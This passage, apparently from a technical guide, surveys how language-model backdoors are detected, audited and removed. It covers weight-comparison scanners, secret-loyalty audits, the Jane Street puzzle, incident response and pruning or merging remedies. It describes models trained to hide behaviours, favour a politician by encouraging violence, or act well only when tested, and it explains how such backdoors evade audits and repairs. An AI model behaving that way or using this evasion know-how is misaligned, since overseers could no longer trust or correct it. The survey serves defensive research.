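The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter scored highest, even though those prompts did not activate the backdoor. An auditor would therefore have known which subject to investigate. Among the 512 free generations, the one relevant text ranked second. In all eight backdoored models they tested, prompts with the real trigger scored far above ordinary ones.

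But the method ranks subjects and does not decide whether a model has a backdoor. Even a clean model has a top-ranked group, and the researchers give no false positive rate for whole models. They also added a few groups close to the triggers, although they argue that any broad set of prompts would include such subjects. When the trigger was an arbitrary string, groups close to it gave no clue to its wording, though high scores for requests about weapons and cyberattacks suggested that someone had tampered with the model's refusals. The signal was also much weaker when a Llama model was the reference for a Qwen suspect.

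If the original model is public, the defender can also ask directly what fine-tuning changed. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The most successful subtracts the old weights from the new ones and breaks the difference into simpler parts:

W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a pattern of activity that the change responds to, u is what the change adds to the model's internal representation, and σ is the strength of that part. The method takes the strongest parts and finds which output words each u makes more or less likely.

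One of the models mentioned whales in its answers when a code appeared in the prompt. The ten highest-ranked words for this model were "whale" and nine common words or fragments such as "the" and "for", so an auditor would have had a good clue without using the trigger. A word related to the backdoor reached the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

The researchers already knew which words to look for, so 11 out of 12 is not a detection rate. A harmless fine-tune about marine life would probably produce "whale" too. To test for this kind of mistake, they trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. For one backdoor that switched off refusals, words about refusal ranked just as high in the control model. The comparison had detected that fine-tuning changed the model's refusals, not that a trigger could disable them. Poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data,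 and the effects of a smaller share might be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes.

Comparing the two models' outputs on ordinary text detected unmodified backdoors about as well as comparing their weights. But an attacker can train a model to hide its differences on ordinary text, or change its weights in ways that defeat the weight comparison. No method withstood both evasions, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend comparing both outputs and weights.

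### Poisoned tasks without a trigger phrase

Sometimes the trigger is a whole kind of task. A model might insert an advertisement whenever someone asks for a poem, so there is no secret phrase to reconstruct. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, October 2026) presents a method for such cases that needs only the outputs of the fine-tuned model and the original model, including the probabilities of the most likely next tokens.

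The method compares those probabilities on 141 tasks and selects the three where the models differ most. It then generates answers to each from both models and looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the original's.

Sun and colleagues tested it on 108 Llama models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and between 10 and 50 poisoned ones. It identified the correct task for 56 models and a wrong task for one, and classified the other 51 as clean. Many of the misses involved weak attacks. Among the 53 models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time, it identified the correct task for 45. It flagged one of 30 clean models, because that model often wrote "make sure" when summarising dialogues.

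Selecting three tasks first was essential, because checking all 141 tasks for repeated phrases flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. But the selection can fail when legitimate fine-tuning covers many tasks. In a test with 12 poisoned models, increasing the number of clean training tasks from 20 to 40 or more reduced correct reports from eight to at most two. The auditor must also think to include the poisoned task in the list. When it was missing, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

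### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better engineering may fix some of these failures, but there is also a theoretical limit. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors can't be detected efficiently, meaning by a test whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. In their setting, a customer pays an untrusted company to train a classifier.

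Part of the proof covers testers who can only send inputs and see outputs. The company adds to the model a hidden check for a digital signature, which someone with the secret key can add to an input by changing it slightly. To find an input on which the clean and backdoored models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, which the proof assumes is infeasible. A tester who could look inside the model might still notice the added check.

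Another part covers testers who can see the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler kind of model that uses random Fourier features, in which the training program draws some of the model's numbers at random and never adjusts them. The company draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution than usual. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a mathematical problem, related to lattices, that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

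The proof means that no efficient scanner can guarantee that a model from an untrusted supplier is free of backdoors. Scanners can still find some backdoors, and Microsoft's found most of those in its tests. Both constructions require control over training or the finished model, so someone who can only plant web pages cannot use them. Goldwasser and colleagues also did not prove that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a large language model from someone who has its weights. The proof concerns detection, so it leaves open whether a developer could disable a backdoor without finding it.

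A developer's choice of scanner depends mostly on what they can access. A customer who uses a model through an interface, without a reference model or output probabilities, has to rely on behavioural audits, which test the model only through its answers to questions.

| Method | Access needed | Backdoors covered | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights of an image classifier | Small patches that cause one label | Does not carry over easily to language models |
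| BAIT | Output probabilities and about 20 clean prompts | Nearly the same answer every time | Varied answers; slow with large vocabularies |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights and other model files | Fixed, memorised triggers for fixed replies or insecure code | Triggers that do not leak or that vary with context |
| Token ranking (ToxScreen) | The model, the feared behaviour and a list of candidates | Triggers on the list | Long triggers missing from the list; models that are easy to jailbreak |
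| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Weights and a clean, preferably related model | Triggers with a recognisable subject | Arbitrary strings; gives a ranking without a verdict |
| Weight comparison | Weights before and after fine-tuning | Behaviours with characteristic words | Disguised weight changes; confusion with harmless fine-tuning |
| Poisoned-task audit | Outputs and token probabilities before and after fine-tuning | Repeated content in one kind of task | Tasks missing from the list; weak attacks; fine-tuning on many tasks |

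## Can questioning a model reveal a hidden behaviour?

A behavioural audit is the main check available to a company that can only send a model questions and read its answers. The auditor tries to provoke behaviour that the ordinary requests in a test set rarely bring out.

### Ways of questioning a model

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried five techniques that use prompts written in advance:

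- Direct questions: the auditor asks the model whom it is secretly loyal to, when, and what it does about it.
- A partly written answer: the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, ending with words such as "My loyalty is to", and lets the model continue.
- Partly written notes: the auditor does the same, but makes the opening look like private notes in which the model plans its answer.
- Plain continuation: the auditor leaves out the chat format and gives the model a sentence to finish, such as "The assistant has a secret loyalty to".
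- Simulated users: the auditor writes the first message, and the model then writes both sides of the conversation.

The middle three techniques rely on a language model continuing whatever text it receives, which means it may finish a sentence that it would not have started. Some commercial interfaces don't let customers write the start of an answer or leave out the chat format, so these customers can use only the first technique and a version of the last.

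An automated auditor is more flexible. It is a second language model that receives written instructions, invents scenarios, plays the user and adapts to the replies. Other models then score the transcripts. Lamerton and Roger used Petri, Anthropic's open-source program for this.

Sometimes an auditor can find out what a model has learned by asking it directly. Qin, Hua and colleagues trained a Llama model on invented documents about a study that had found bananas dangerous for people with peanut allergies. They analysed the model's internal activity to try to trace its warnings about bananas back to the peanut allergy, but failed. They point out that an auditor could simply have asked the model who should not eat bananas. Asking works for a false belief the model states openly, but may not work for behaviour that someone has trained it to hide.

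### A hidden loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger studied secret loyalties, in which a model covertly favours a particular person or organisation. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, to favour one unnamed politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in ways that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence. They also trained the models to refuse such requests on behalf of other politicians and to treat moderate supporters normally.

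After training, each model showed the behaviour in about 70% of 200 new conversations that met the condition. It did so in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1% of conversations with a different politician.

The researchers then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. At each level, they used ten prompts per technique and collected three answers to each prompt, for 30 answers per technique and 150 in total. The table shows how many of the 150 revealed the loyalty.

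| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The condition, but not the politician | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The politician, but not the condition | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Both | 7 | 20 | 25 |

An auditor who knew only the politician did best by asking the middle-sized model direct questions, which revealed the loyalty in five of 30 answers (17%). The original Qwen models produced no confirmed detections at any level.

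These figures are rates per answer, so they make the audits at the fourth level look weaker than they were. An auditor who read all 150 answers from any of the three models would have seen at least five correct ones, but would have had difficulty recognising them, because models often invent secret loyalties when pressed. Across all the models in the study, a language model acting as judge flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, and the researchers confirmed only 71 by hand. They could check the answers because they already knew the loyalty, which a real auditor would not.

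They also counted an answer only if it gave the right politician, condition and behaviour. This rule excluded partial clues that a real auditor might have followed up. It may explain part of the improvement at the fourth level, where the prompts already named the politician.

A technique with no detections in 30 answers could still have a true detection rate of up to 11%. That limit could be above 25%, because the 30 answers came from only ten prompts.

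A blunt question about loyalty is also very unlike the situation in which these models misbehaved. According to the automated auditor's instructions, the loyalty also depended on evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's test, and a direct question by its nature does not provide that evidence.

### The automated auditor and the clean model that looked guilty

Petri can stage a situation instead of asking about it. The researchers ran 20 Petri audits for each model at each level. At the first four levels, the scores for the trained models were largely indistinguishable from those for the original ones. (They left the smallest model out of this comparison because its scores varied too much.)

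At the fifth level, Petri had full information and posed as angry supporters of the politician who were ready for extreme action. The researchers read the transcripts and found the behaviour in eight of 20 audits of the smallest model, ten of 20 of the middle one and eight of 20 of the largest. They also found it in 14 of 20 audits of the smallest model's original version, which had never received the training. That version was probably bad at refusing extreme requests. Without the original for comparison, an auditor could have taken eight out of 20 as proof of a loyalty. An auditor who tested only the original could have wrongly concluded that it had a loyalty too, because it showed the behaviour more often.

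A better check is to repeat the audit with other names, as the researchers did with the middle-sized model and four other politicians. The politician the model was actually loyal to stood out on three of Petri's four scores. With the prewritten prompts, the model revealed a loyalty to that politician in nine of 50 answers (18%), compared with two to four of 50 (4% to 8%) for each of the others. A difference between 18% and 8% could be due to chance with 50 answers each. When Petri knew the politician but not the condition, the comparison showed no meaningful difference.

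Three other versions of the middle-sized model learned the loyalty from data that was mostly harmless. Even with full information, Petri triggered the behaviour in only three of 60 audits of these models, although it had appeared in 56% to 65% of the researchers' own test conversations. Lamerton and Roger take this as a sign that the training produced an unusually narrow behaviour. If so, real users who phrased their requests differently might rarely trigger it either, which would make these models harder to audit and less dangerous than the 70% figure suggests. The researchers warn that an attacker with better data could make the behaviour more reliable.

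### Reading the training data instead

Lamerton and Roger also had Claude Haiku 4.5 review the training data. They gave it a random sample of 100 training conversations from each of those three mixtures and asked it to rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. The instructions did not mention politicians or loyalties.

| Share of the data poisoned | Poisoned conversations expected among 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among those rated 5 | Precision |
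|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Someone who had the data but didn't know what to look for therefore did better than an auditor who knew the condition and questioned the model. An auditor could also learn from one flagged conversation which politician to ask about, information that was missing in the failed audits.

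The paper concludes that this method finds poisoned examples "reliably", which is too strong for such small numbers. One correct flag out of three is compatible with a true precision from about 6% to 79%. The top rating also seems to have missed half or more of the poisoned conversations, judging by the number expected in each sample. This poison was conspicuous because the conversations openly encouraged harm. Examples that taught a model to quietly recommend one company's products would be much blander. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that attackers can write training data that gets past such a reviewer, as Draganov and colleagues did.

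### Audits that succeeded

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues organised an auditing game in which one team trained a language model to have a hidden objective and other teams investigated the model with different kinds of access. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, direct questions never revealed the objective under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, could recover it. Researchers later used the same game to test automated investigators. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that could analyse data as well as chat with the model.

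Qin and colleagues ran a smaller game in which the auditor knew the bad behaviour but not what triggered it. Hua trained a model to give a fixed reply objecting to pseudoscience, and told Qin only the words of the reply. Qin searched for internal features that made the model more likely to produce it. He found features for astrological signs and divine guidance, along with irrelevant ones such as medical conditions. He then wrote prompts combining these subjects to see which ones produced the reply. The trigger was a mention of astrology in prophetic-sounding language. The fixed reply probably made this easier, since its wording was a clue to the subject. The method failed in the more realistic banana experiment.

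Other audits have succeeded by varying the questions. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret geopolitical loyalty. None of the models reveals its behaviour when asked directly. An automated investigator did best with tools that used other language models to write diverse prompts for the model being tested. These tools don't require access to that model's weights. It can therefore be worth continuing to question a model after direct questions fail.

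Success depended heavily on how the models learned the behaviour. Models that learned it from documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and extra training against confessing made the audits harder still. Lamerton and Roger's models learned from example conversations, so they belong to the group that is harder to audit.

Hints help too. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), auditors had to say which of two nearly identical models had been trained on harmful data. With hints, auditors using one family of methods picked the right image classifier every time. Auditors also needed some hints about the behaviour to audit language models effectively.

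### Jane Street's puzzle

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street published three language models with backdoors and invited the public to find them. Each was a version of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. The firm also published a much smaller warm-up model. Entrants could download the weights or use an interface that returned the models' answers and internal activity. The firm did not tell entrants what the hidden behaviours were.

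Jane Street announced the results on 12 May. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* and a correction by one entrant, Adam Kruger, both report them:

| Model | Trigger | Target behaviour | Entrants who found it, out of about 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in words | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A grid of dots and letter Os | Works out the next step of the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation | 3 |
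| Models 2 and 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |

Random prompting rarely found anything, as would be expected when triggers are rare. Careful prompting produced repeatable false leads. In "My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge", the entrant found that model 1 wrote insecure password checks when a system message (an instruction placed before the conversation) said the year was 2025, and safer ones without the message. This looked like a backdoor, but the system message "Hello." had the same effect. The entrant also ruled out a promising trigger for model 2 because it produced the same behaviour in model 1.

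In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) announced in March that he had solved all the models. His main evidence was that each model normally refused to write "I hate you" 100 times but agreed after a particular system message. For model 1, the message gave the date as October 2025, and other months had no effect. After Jane Street published the answers, he wrote that he had been wrong about every model and that they had only been following the role or situation he gave them. He now recommends measuring how often a model without the backdoor behaves the same way. That comparison also exposed the problem with Petri's results.

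The successful entrants whose methods are known compared the suspect with the original model. For the warm-up, several of them exaggerated the difference between the two sets of weights:

W(α) = W_original + α × (W_suspect − W_original)

Setting α to 1 gives the suspect model, and larger values strengthen whatever its extra training added. At an α of about 5, the warm-up model began writing out the golden ratio without any trigger. At 10, it mostly produced gibberish. Entrants who saw the golden ratio could guess that the trigger involved mathematical constants. The backdoor also responded to many general mentions of pi, which made guessing easier.

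*looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes how an entrant found the trigger for model 1. He spent about a month trying prompts and studying internal activity, then abandoned both methods on the last day and compared the weights. The changes in several early layers pointed to tokens containing "O" and ".O". He gave lists of such tokens to Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life, and he confirmed this by sending model 1 small grids. Model 2 treated the same kind of grid as a drawing. Kruger's own analysis had found the same characters, but he had discarded them as noise because they did not look like words.

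One method from the puzzle could help customers who cannot see the weights, provided they have access to the original model and an interface that returns probabilities. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes comparing the suspect model's next-token probabilities with the original's and repeatedly following the tokens that are more probable under the suspect model. On the warm-up model, this also produced the golden ratio. On the large models, it led to encyclopedia-like text in Hebrew, Korean and German. The entrants spent a long time on this text, which seems to have been a false lead.

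Entrants did not find the backdoors in models 2 and 3, even with the models' weights and a clean original. They were volunteers with limited money and time, so their failure doesn't prove that those backdoors are impossible to find. But a company that can only question a model through an interface would usually have less access than these entrants did.

### Choosing what to test

Auditors did best when they knew what the bad behaviour was or who it would benefit, or had a clean model for comparison. Companies often lack a clean model, but they can work out who would gain from corrupting their product and what that person would want it to do.

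For the household-repair model, the beneficiaries might include six boiler manufacturers, and the feared behaviour might be telling customers to replace a boiler that could be repaired. The company could write five situations in which such advice would be profitable, such as an old boiler in winter or a customer who mentions an insurance payout. Running 20 conversations for each combination of manufacturer and situation would take 600 in total. The auditor should play a believable customer instead of asking the model about its loyalties, and change only the manufacturer's name within each situation. If the model recommends replacement equally often for every manufacturer, it may just be too cautious. If it does so far more often for one manufacturer's boilers, the company should investigate.

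The number of combinations to test grows quickly when the company knows less about what to look for. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible beneficiary under every plausible condition, but warn that this soon becomes too expensive. With 100 beneficiaries, 100 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, an auditor would need 200,000 conversations, so it makes sense to start with the combinations that could do the most harm.

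Lamerton and Roger's audits failed mainly because they rarely recreated the kind of conversation that triggered the loyalty. Repeating the same questions more times would not have fixed that.

The company should report exactly what it tested, for example: "We found no favouritism in 600 conversations covering six manufacturers and five situations." This is more useful if the company also publishes the prompts and the results for each manufacturer. Such a result does not show that the model has no hidden loyalties. Lamerton and Roger's audits also found nothing at the first three levels of knowledge, even though all three models had the loyalty.

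## What should a developer do when a check raises suspicion?

Suppose a scanner flags an odd reaction to the word "marmalade" two days before the household-repair model goes on sale. The company does not know whether this is a backdoor, an innocent fault or a false alarm. While it investigates, it must keep the model away from customers and preserve the evidence.

### The order of response

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts the usual stages of a cybersecurity response to AI. The coalition is a project of the standards body OASIS. Together with other guidance, its framework supports this order:

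1. Stop the release. If customers already use the model, move them to the last approved version or switch off the features that could do harm.
2. Preserve the evidence before changing anything. Copy the model files, checkpoints, training data, code and settings, and record their hashes. Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems* adds logs of prompts, tool use and changes to the system's memory.
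3. Repeat the check on a clean comparison model.
4. Search for the source. Manifests and checkpoint records show which data and code entered the run, and when.
5. List every model and product that used the same data, checkpoint or files, including any model trained on the suspect's output.
6. Tell affected customers and the supplier of the material, and tell the authorities where the law requires it.
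7. Repair or replace the model, and test it again before release.

The company should decide in advance who can order a shutdown. In the coalition's sample plan, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and engineers carry it out. The coalition also recommends keeping an inventory of datasets and models, because step 5 is slow if staff have to compile one during an emergency.

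Stopping harm and preserving evidence can conflict, for instance if engineers overwrite the suspect model with an older one. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises stopping ongoing harm first and making containment reversible. A company can stop the harm and preserve the evidence by switching customers to an older version while leaving the suspect files untouched. If the suspect model could use tools, the company should also replace any passwords and keys the model could access.

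*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident*, a forum post, recommends recording the full sequence of prompts and outputs and keeping observations apart from explanations. For example, staff might record that the model replied "The tide is out" in 19 of 20 tries, and separately list "Our data supplier poisoned the model" as a possible explanation. Staff who adopt an explanation too early may stop looking for others.

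The law may also restrict what the company can change. According to Standard Intelligence's *Incident Response*, a vendor's guide, Article 73(6) of the EU's AI Act forbids changes that could affect the later search for causes until the company has informed the authorities. That article covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems, so it would not normally apply to a suspicious scan before release. A company whose product has hurt someone should get legal advice before altering the model.

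### Telling a real finding from a false alarm

The developer should ask each question several times, because a single answer proves little, whether odd or normal. Microsoft points out that a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow.

The strongest confirmation combines a reproducible trigger, a matched control model and a link to particular training examples. To make the control, the company starts from the same base model and repeats the fine-tuning without the suspicious examples. It then puts the same 100 questions to both models. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

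| Questions | Suspect model: "The tide is out" | Control model: "The tide is out" |
|---|---|---|
| With "marmalade" | 94 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| With "custard" instead | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| With neither word | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

This would be hard to explain as chance or as a general weakness of the base model. If the control gave the same reply just as often, the examples left out could not be the cause, although the base model might still have a backdoor of its own. The questions should be new because when a scanner tries thousands of strings, one will always score best, and it may have done so by luck.

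The control also tests whether particular data caused the behaviour. If removing 100 examples from one supplier makes the behaviour disappear, those examples caused it. They may still be an honest mistake, like the wrong boiler pressures described earlier. The company has to fix the model either way, but it only needs to look for an attacker if someone poisoned the data deliberately.

A company that downloaded its model usually cannot make such a control. If the model is a modified copy, the next best comparison is the publisher's original version, followed by a closely related model. Kruger's false leads in the Jane Street puzzle show why some comparison is necessary. A warning that can't be confirmed may still be real, since the scanner may have found only a fragment of the trigger. If the company can't explain the warning, it should treat it as unresolved.

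### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | A record of when the poison entered | All later training | Removes this poison if the checkpoint predates it |
| Remove the data and retrain | The data and a way to find the poison | A new training run | Cut attack success from 74% to 2% in Tran and colleagues' worst case |
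| Fine-tune on clean data | The weights and trusted examples | Usually hours of computing | Anything from near-complete removal to almost no effect |
| Prune, edit or merge weights | The weights, and often a trigger or clean model | Minutes to hours, and some loss of ability | Large reductions for the backdoors tested |
| Discard the model | A replacement | Repeating the adaptation and testing | Removes this model's backdoor, but the replacement may have another |

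Returning to an earlier checkpoint takes the least effort of these options if the poison arrived late, for example in a fine-tuning file. *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends keeping old versions of both data and models for this purpose. Returning to a checkpoint works badly when the poison is scattered through the pretraining data. In the 250-document experiment, a model would already have trained on about 125 of the poisoned documents by the halfway checkpoint, roughly the number at which the larger models began to respond.

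Retraining without the poisoned data is the option with the clearest rationale because it removes the cause, but it works only if the developer finds enough of that data. Retraining on a small fine-tuning set may take a few hours, while repeating pretraining is so expensive that developers have a strong incentive to try something cheaper.

A company that downloaded the model may do best to discard it. The company should first check whether the problem came from its own fine-tuning data, because a replacement fine-tuned on the same data would learn the same behaviour.

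### Why more training is an unreliable cure

In Sleeper Agents, an influential set of experiments published in 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave helpfully during evaluation and harmfully in apparent real use. The trigger could be as ordinary as the current year in the model's instructions (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026).

The researchers then tried to train the behaviour away, but the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) summarises one finding, that adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Inputs that only resembled the trigger would then stop setting off the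 backdoor, so the model would look better in tests while the real trigger still worked.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that the backdoors planted by Hubinger and colleagues lasted best in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Because Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors on purpose, the experiments show that safety training can fail, but not how often it would fail against a real attacker.

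Later evidence is mixed. Clean fine-tuning almost eliminated a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' Llama model but hardly affected those in Boisvert and colleagues' agents. *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) found that neither supervised fine-tuning nor preference training was useful for removing backdoors.

In a broader comparison, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*) planted six backdoors in each of two models with about 4 billion parameters. After clean fine-tuning, the average attack success rate was still 69% in Gemma 3 and 65% in Qwen3. The standard deviations were above 40 percentage points, so fine-tuning must have worked far better on some backdoors than on others. A developer who doesn't know which kind of backdoor a model has can't tell whether fine-tuning will remove it.

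Knowing the trigger helps. When Kim and colleagues added it to ordinary prompts and trained the models to answer normally, the averages fell to about 29% and 30%.

### Merging, flushing and pruning

Newer methods try to weaken the backdoor more directly. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, dilute the suspect model with a clean one. They fine-tune a trusted base model on about a tenth of the usual training data, then merge the two sets of weights. In the simplest form of merging,

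W_merged = t × W_clean + (1 − t) × W_suspect

where t sets the clean model's share. If a weight is 0.2 in the clean model and 0.8 in the suspect, a half-and-half merge makes it 0.5. Lethe normally uses a variant that follows a curve between the two models, and it also adds dictionary definitions of key words to each prompt. The definitions did little by themselves. In one Llama-2 test, they left the attack success rate at 98%, while merging alone reduced it to 13% and the combination to 3%.

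*BackFlush* takes a different approach. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, teach the suspect model some harmless extra material and then make it unlearn that material, expecting the backdoor to disappear as well. During the unlearning step, they minimise

L = 1 − cos(h, −h₀)

together with the ordinary loss on clean examples. Here h₀ is the model's original internal representation of the extra material, h is the current one, and cos measures how closely two directions agree. The value starts at 2 and reaches 0 when the representation points the opposite way.

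Li and colleagues' method, DeCNIP, suppresses individual neurons. It searches for short strings that make the model treat harmful requests like ordinary ones, then looks for neurons that respond much more strongly when such a string is present. For example, if a neuron's average activity rises from 0.8 to 2.4, the increase is 1.6, or twice the normal level. This exceeds the limits used for Llama-2, so DeCNIP shrinks that neuron's weights. It changes about 0.1% of neurons.

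NEEDLE, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, edits the weights after someone has found the trigger. It compares the model's activity with and without the trigger to find a backdoor direction, b, with length 1. The basic edit is

W_new = W − b(bᵀW)

which stops a layer from writing anything in that direction. If the layer would have written (3, 4) and b is (0, 1), it now writes (3, 0). Kim and colleagues found that this direction overlapped with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, the basic edit raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE protects the refusal directions, which reduced the increase to about 6 points.

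The table gives a selection of results. Lower perplexity is better.

| Method and model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Effect on ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethe, Llama-2, emotion labels | 100% | 3.1% | Accuracy from 91.3% to 93.0% |
| Lethe, DeepSeek-R1 (7 billion), chat with a topic as trigger | 75% | 16% | Score from 74% to 85% |
| BackFlush, Mistral | 93.6% | 1.0% | Perplexity from 5.73 to 6.39 |
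| BackFlush, Llama | 93.3% | 0.8% | Perplexity from 5.83 to 7.28 |
| BackFlush, Qwen 2.5 | 98.5% | 0.7% | Perplexity from 5.50 to 6.13 |
| DeCNIP, average of five models | 65.2% | 2.5% | About 3% lower |
| NEEDLE, Gemma 3 | 99.5% | 1.7% | 0.5% lower |
| NEEDLE, Qwen3 | 99.1% | 5.0% | 0.7% lower |

These are large improvements on average, but there were some failures. NEEDLE left one backdoor in Qwen3 working 15.5% of the time. That backdoor made the model refuse legitimate requests, so removing it conflicted with protecting refusals. In one chat test, Lethe lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on clean inputs from 93% to 79%, where the attack had succeeded only 5% of the time before treatment. When attackers prepared for Lethe, between 9% and 15% of attacks still succeeded after treatment.

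Lethe takes 20 to 35 minutes of training, compared with more than 150 for full fine-tuning, but it requires a base model that the developer trusts. BackFlush removes backdoors without a trusted base model, although its separate detection step needs a clean model. BackFlush describes its Llama and Qwen models as having 1 billion parameters in one place and 7 or 8 billion in another, so the size of the successfully treated models is unclear.

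DeCNIP's search mostly found gibberish that looked nothing like the planted triggers. Similar searches by Hughes and colleagues found ordinary jailbreaks, so finding such a string is poor evidence that a model has a backdoor. Suppressing the neurons still disabled the planted triggers. However, every backdoor in the study unlocked harmful requests, and suppressing the neurons may simply have strengthened refusals, so the result may not apply to a backdoor that recommends one brand of boiler. The method also reduced attack success from 57% to 7% in a Llama-2 model with 70 billion parameters, the largest model in any of these four studies.

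### Has the backdoor really gone?

The researchers could measure how often the attack succeeded after the repair because they had planted the triggers themselves. A company that uses Lethe or BackFlush because it doesn't know the trigger can't do this, and it would see the same normal answers before and after a failed repair.

The choice of test triggers matters too. BackFlush's tests covered typing errors, repeated words, phrases and patterns, while DeCNIP and NEEDLE used fixed words or phrases. None of these tests shows what would happen to a backdoor triggered by a topic, the kind that gave Lethe its weakest chat results.

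A model may also have several backdoors. Huang and colleagues planted two to four at a time in Qwen3-8B agents, then trained each agent to ignore one known trigger. This also disabled 52 of the 60 other backdoors they checked, but the remaining eight still worked at least 5% of the time. A developer that removes one backdoor could therefore leave others in the same model.

They also tested whether they could remove an unknown backdoor by installing a second, known one and then unlearning it. Installing the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 runs. In some other runs, the old trigger began to set off the new action. Unlearning the second backdoor then brought the first one's success rate below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs with detailed scores. In one example, the model behaved normally again, but traces of the original trigger remained in its internal activity.

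*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports a search model in which the backdoor that the defenders had planted disappeared while the original one survived. If a developer's own planted backdoor disappears, that is therefore encouraging, but it does not prove that an unknown one has gone.

A developer can also test how easily the backdoor returns after treatment. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warned that a treated model can keep features from which an attacker could rebuild the backdoor. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), about 50 poisoned examples restored high attack success in models treated by pruning. That comparison did not include a model that had never had a backdoor. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 examples to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, so quick relearning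 is suspicious only if a clean model learns the backdoor more slowly.

For the household-repair model, the company should test "marmalade" in new questions, along with misspellings, translations and related words such as "jam". It should also rerun the scanner and the behavioural audits, check that the model still refuses dangerous requests, and look for "The tide is out" in answers to ordinary questions. If 300 independent questions containing "marmalade" never produce the sentence, the rule of three puts this trigger's success rate below about 1%, though that limit does not cover triggers the company has not tried.

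## How much caution is called for in safety-relevant products?

None of the checks described so far can prove that a model has no backdoor, so some doubt remains whenever a developer releases one. How much doubt is acceptable depends on how much harm the model could cause if it fails. Developers therefore need the most caution with safety-relevant products, meaning those whose failure could injure people or disable an essential service.

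### The same doubt in three products

Suppose a company uses one downloaded model in a writing aid, a medical adviser and a self-driving car. Its tests cannot rule out one dangerous output in every 100,000 uses. The harm to expect over a year is roughly

expected harm = uses × chance of a dangerous output × chance that nobody stops it × damage per case

With a million uses a year, each product could produce ten dangerous outputs. The last row of the table uses invented numbers.

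| | Writing aid | Medical adviser | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A false or embarrassing sentence | A wrong dose, or a heart attack mistaken for indigestion | A collision |
| Exposure | The writer and the readers | Patients, many of them already ill | Passengers and everyone nearby |
| Reversibility | The writer can delete the sentence | Possible if someone notices soon enough | Often impossible |
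| Time to intervene | Minutes or days | Minutes or days, but the patient may not recognise the mistake | A second or two |
| Dangerous outputs that someone stops | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

On these numbers, the same model causes one bad sentence, five cases of patients following dangerous advice, and nine collisions. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second, so a driver who needs two seconds to take over travels about 56 metres before doing so. Car makers have long reasoned this way. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, rates hazards by severity, exposure and controllability (whether people can still avoid the harm).

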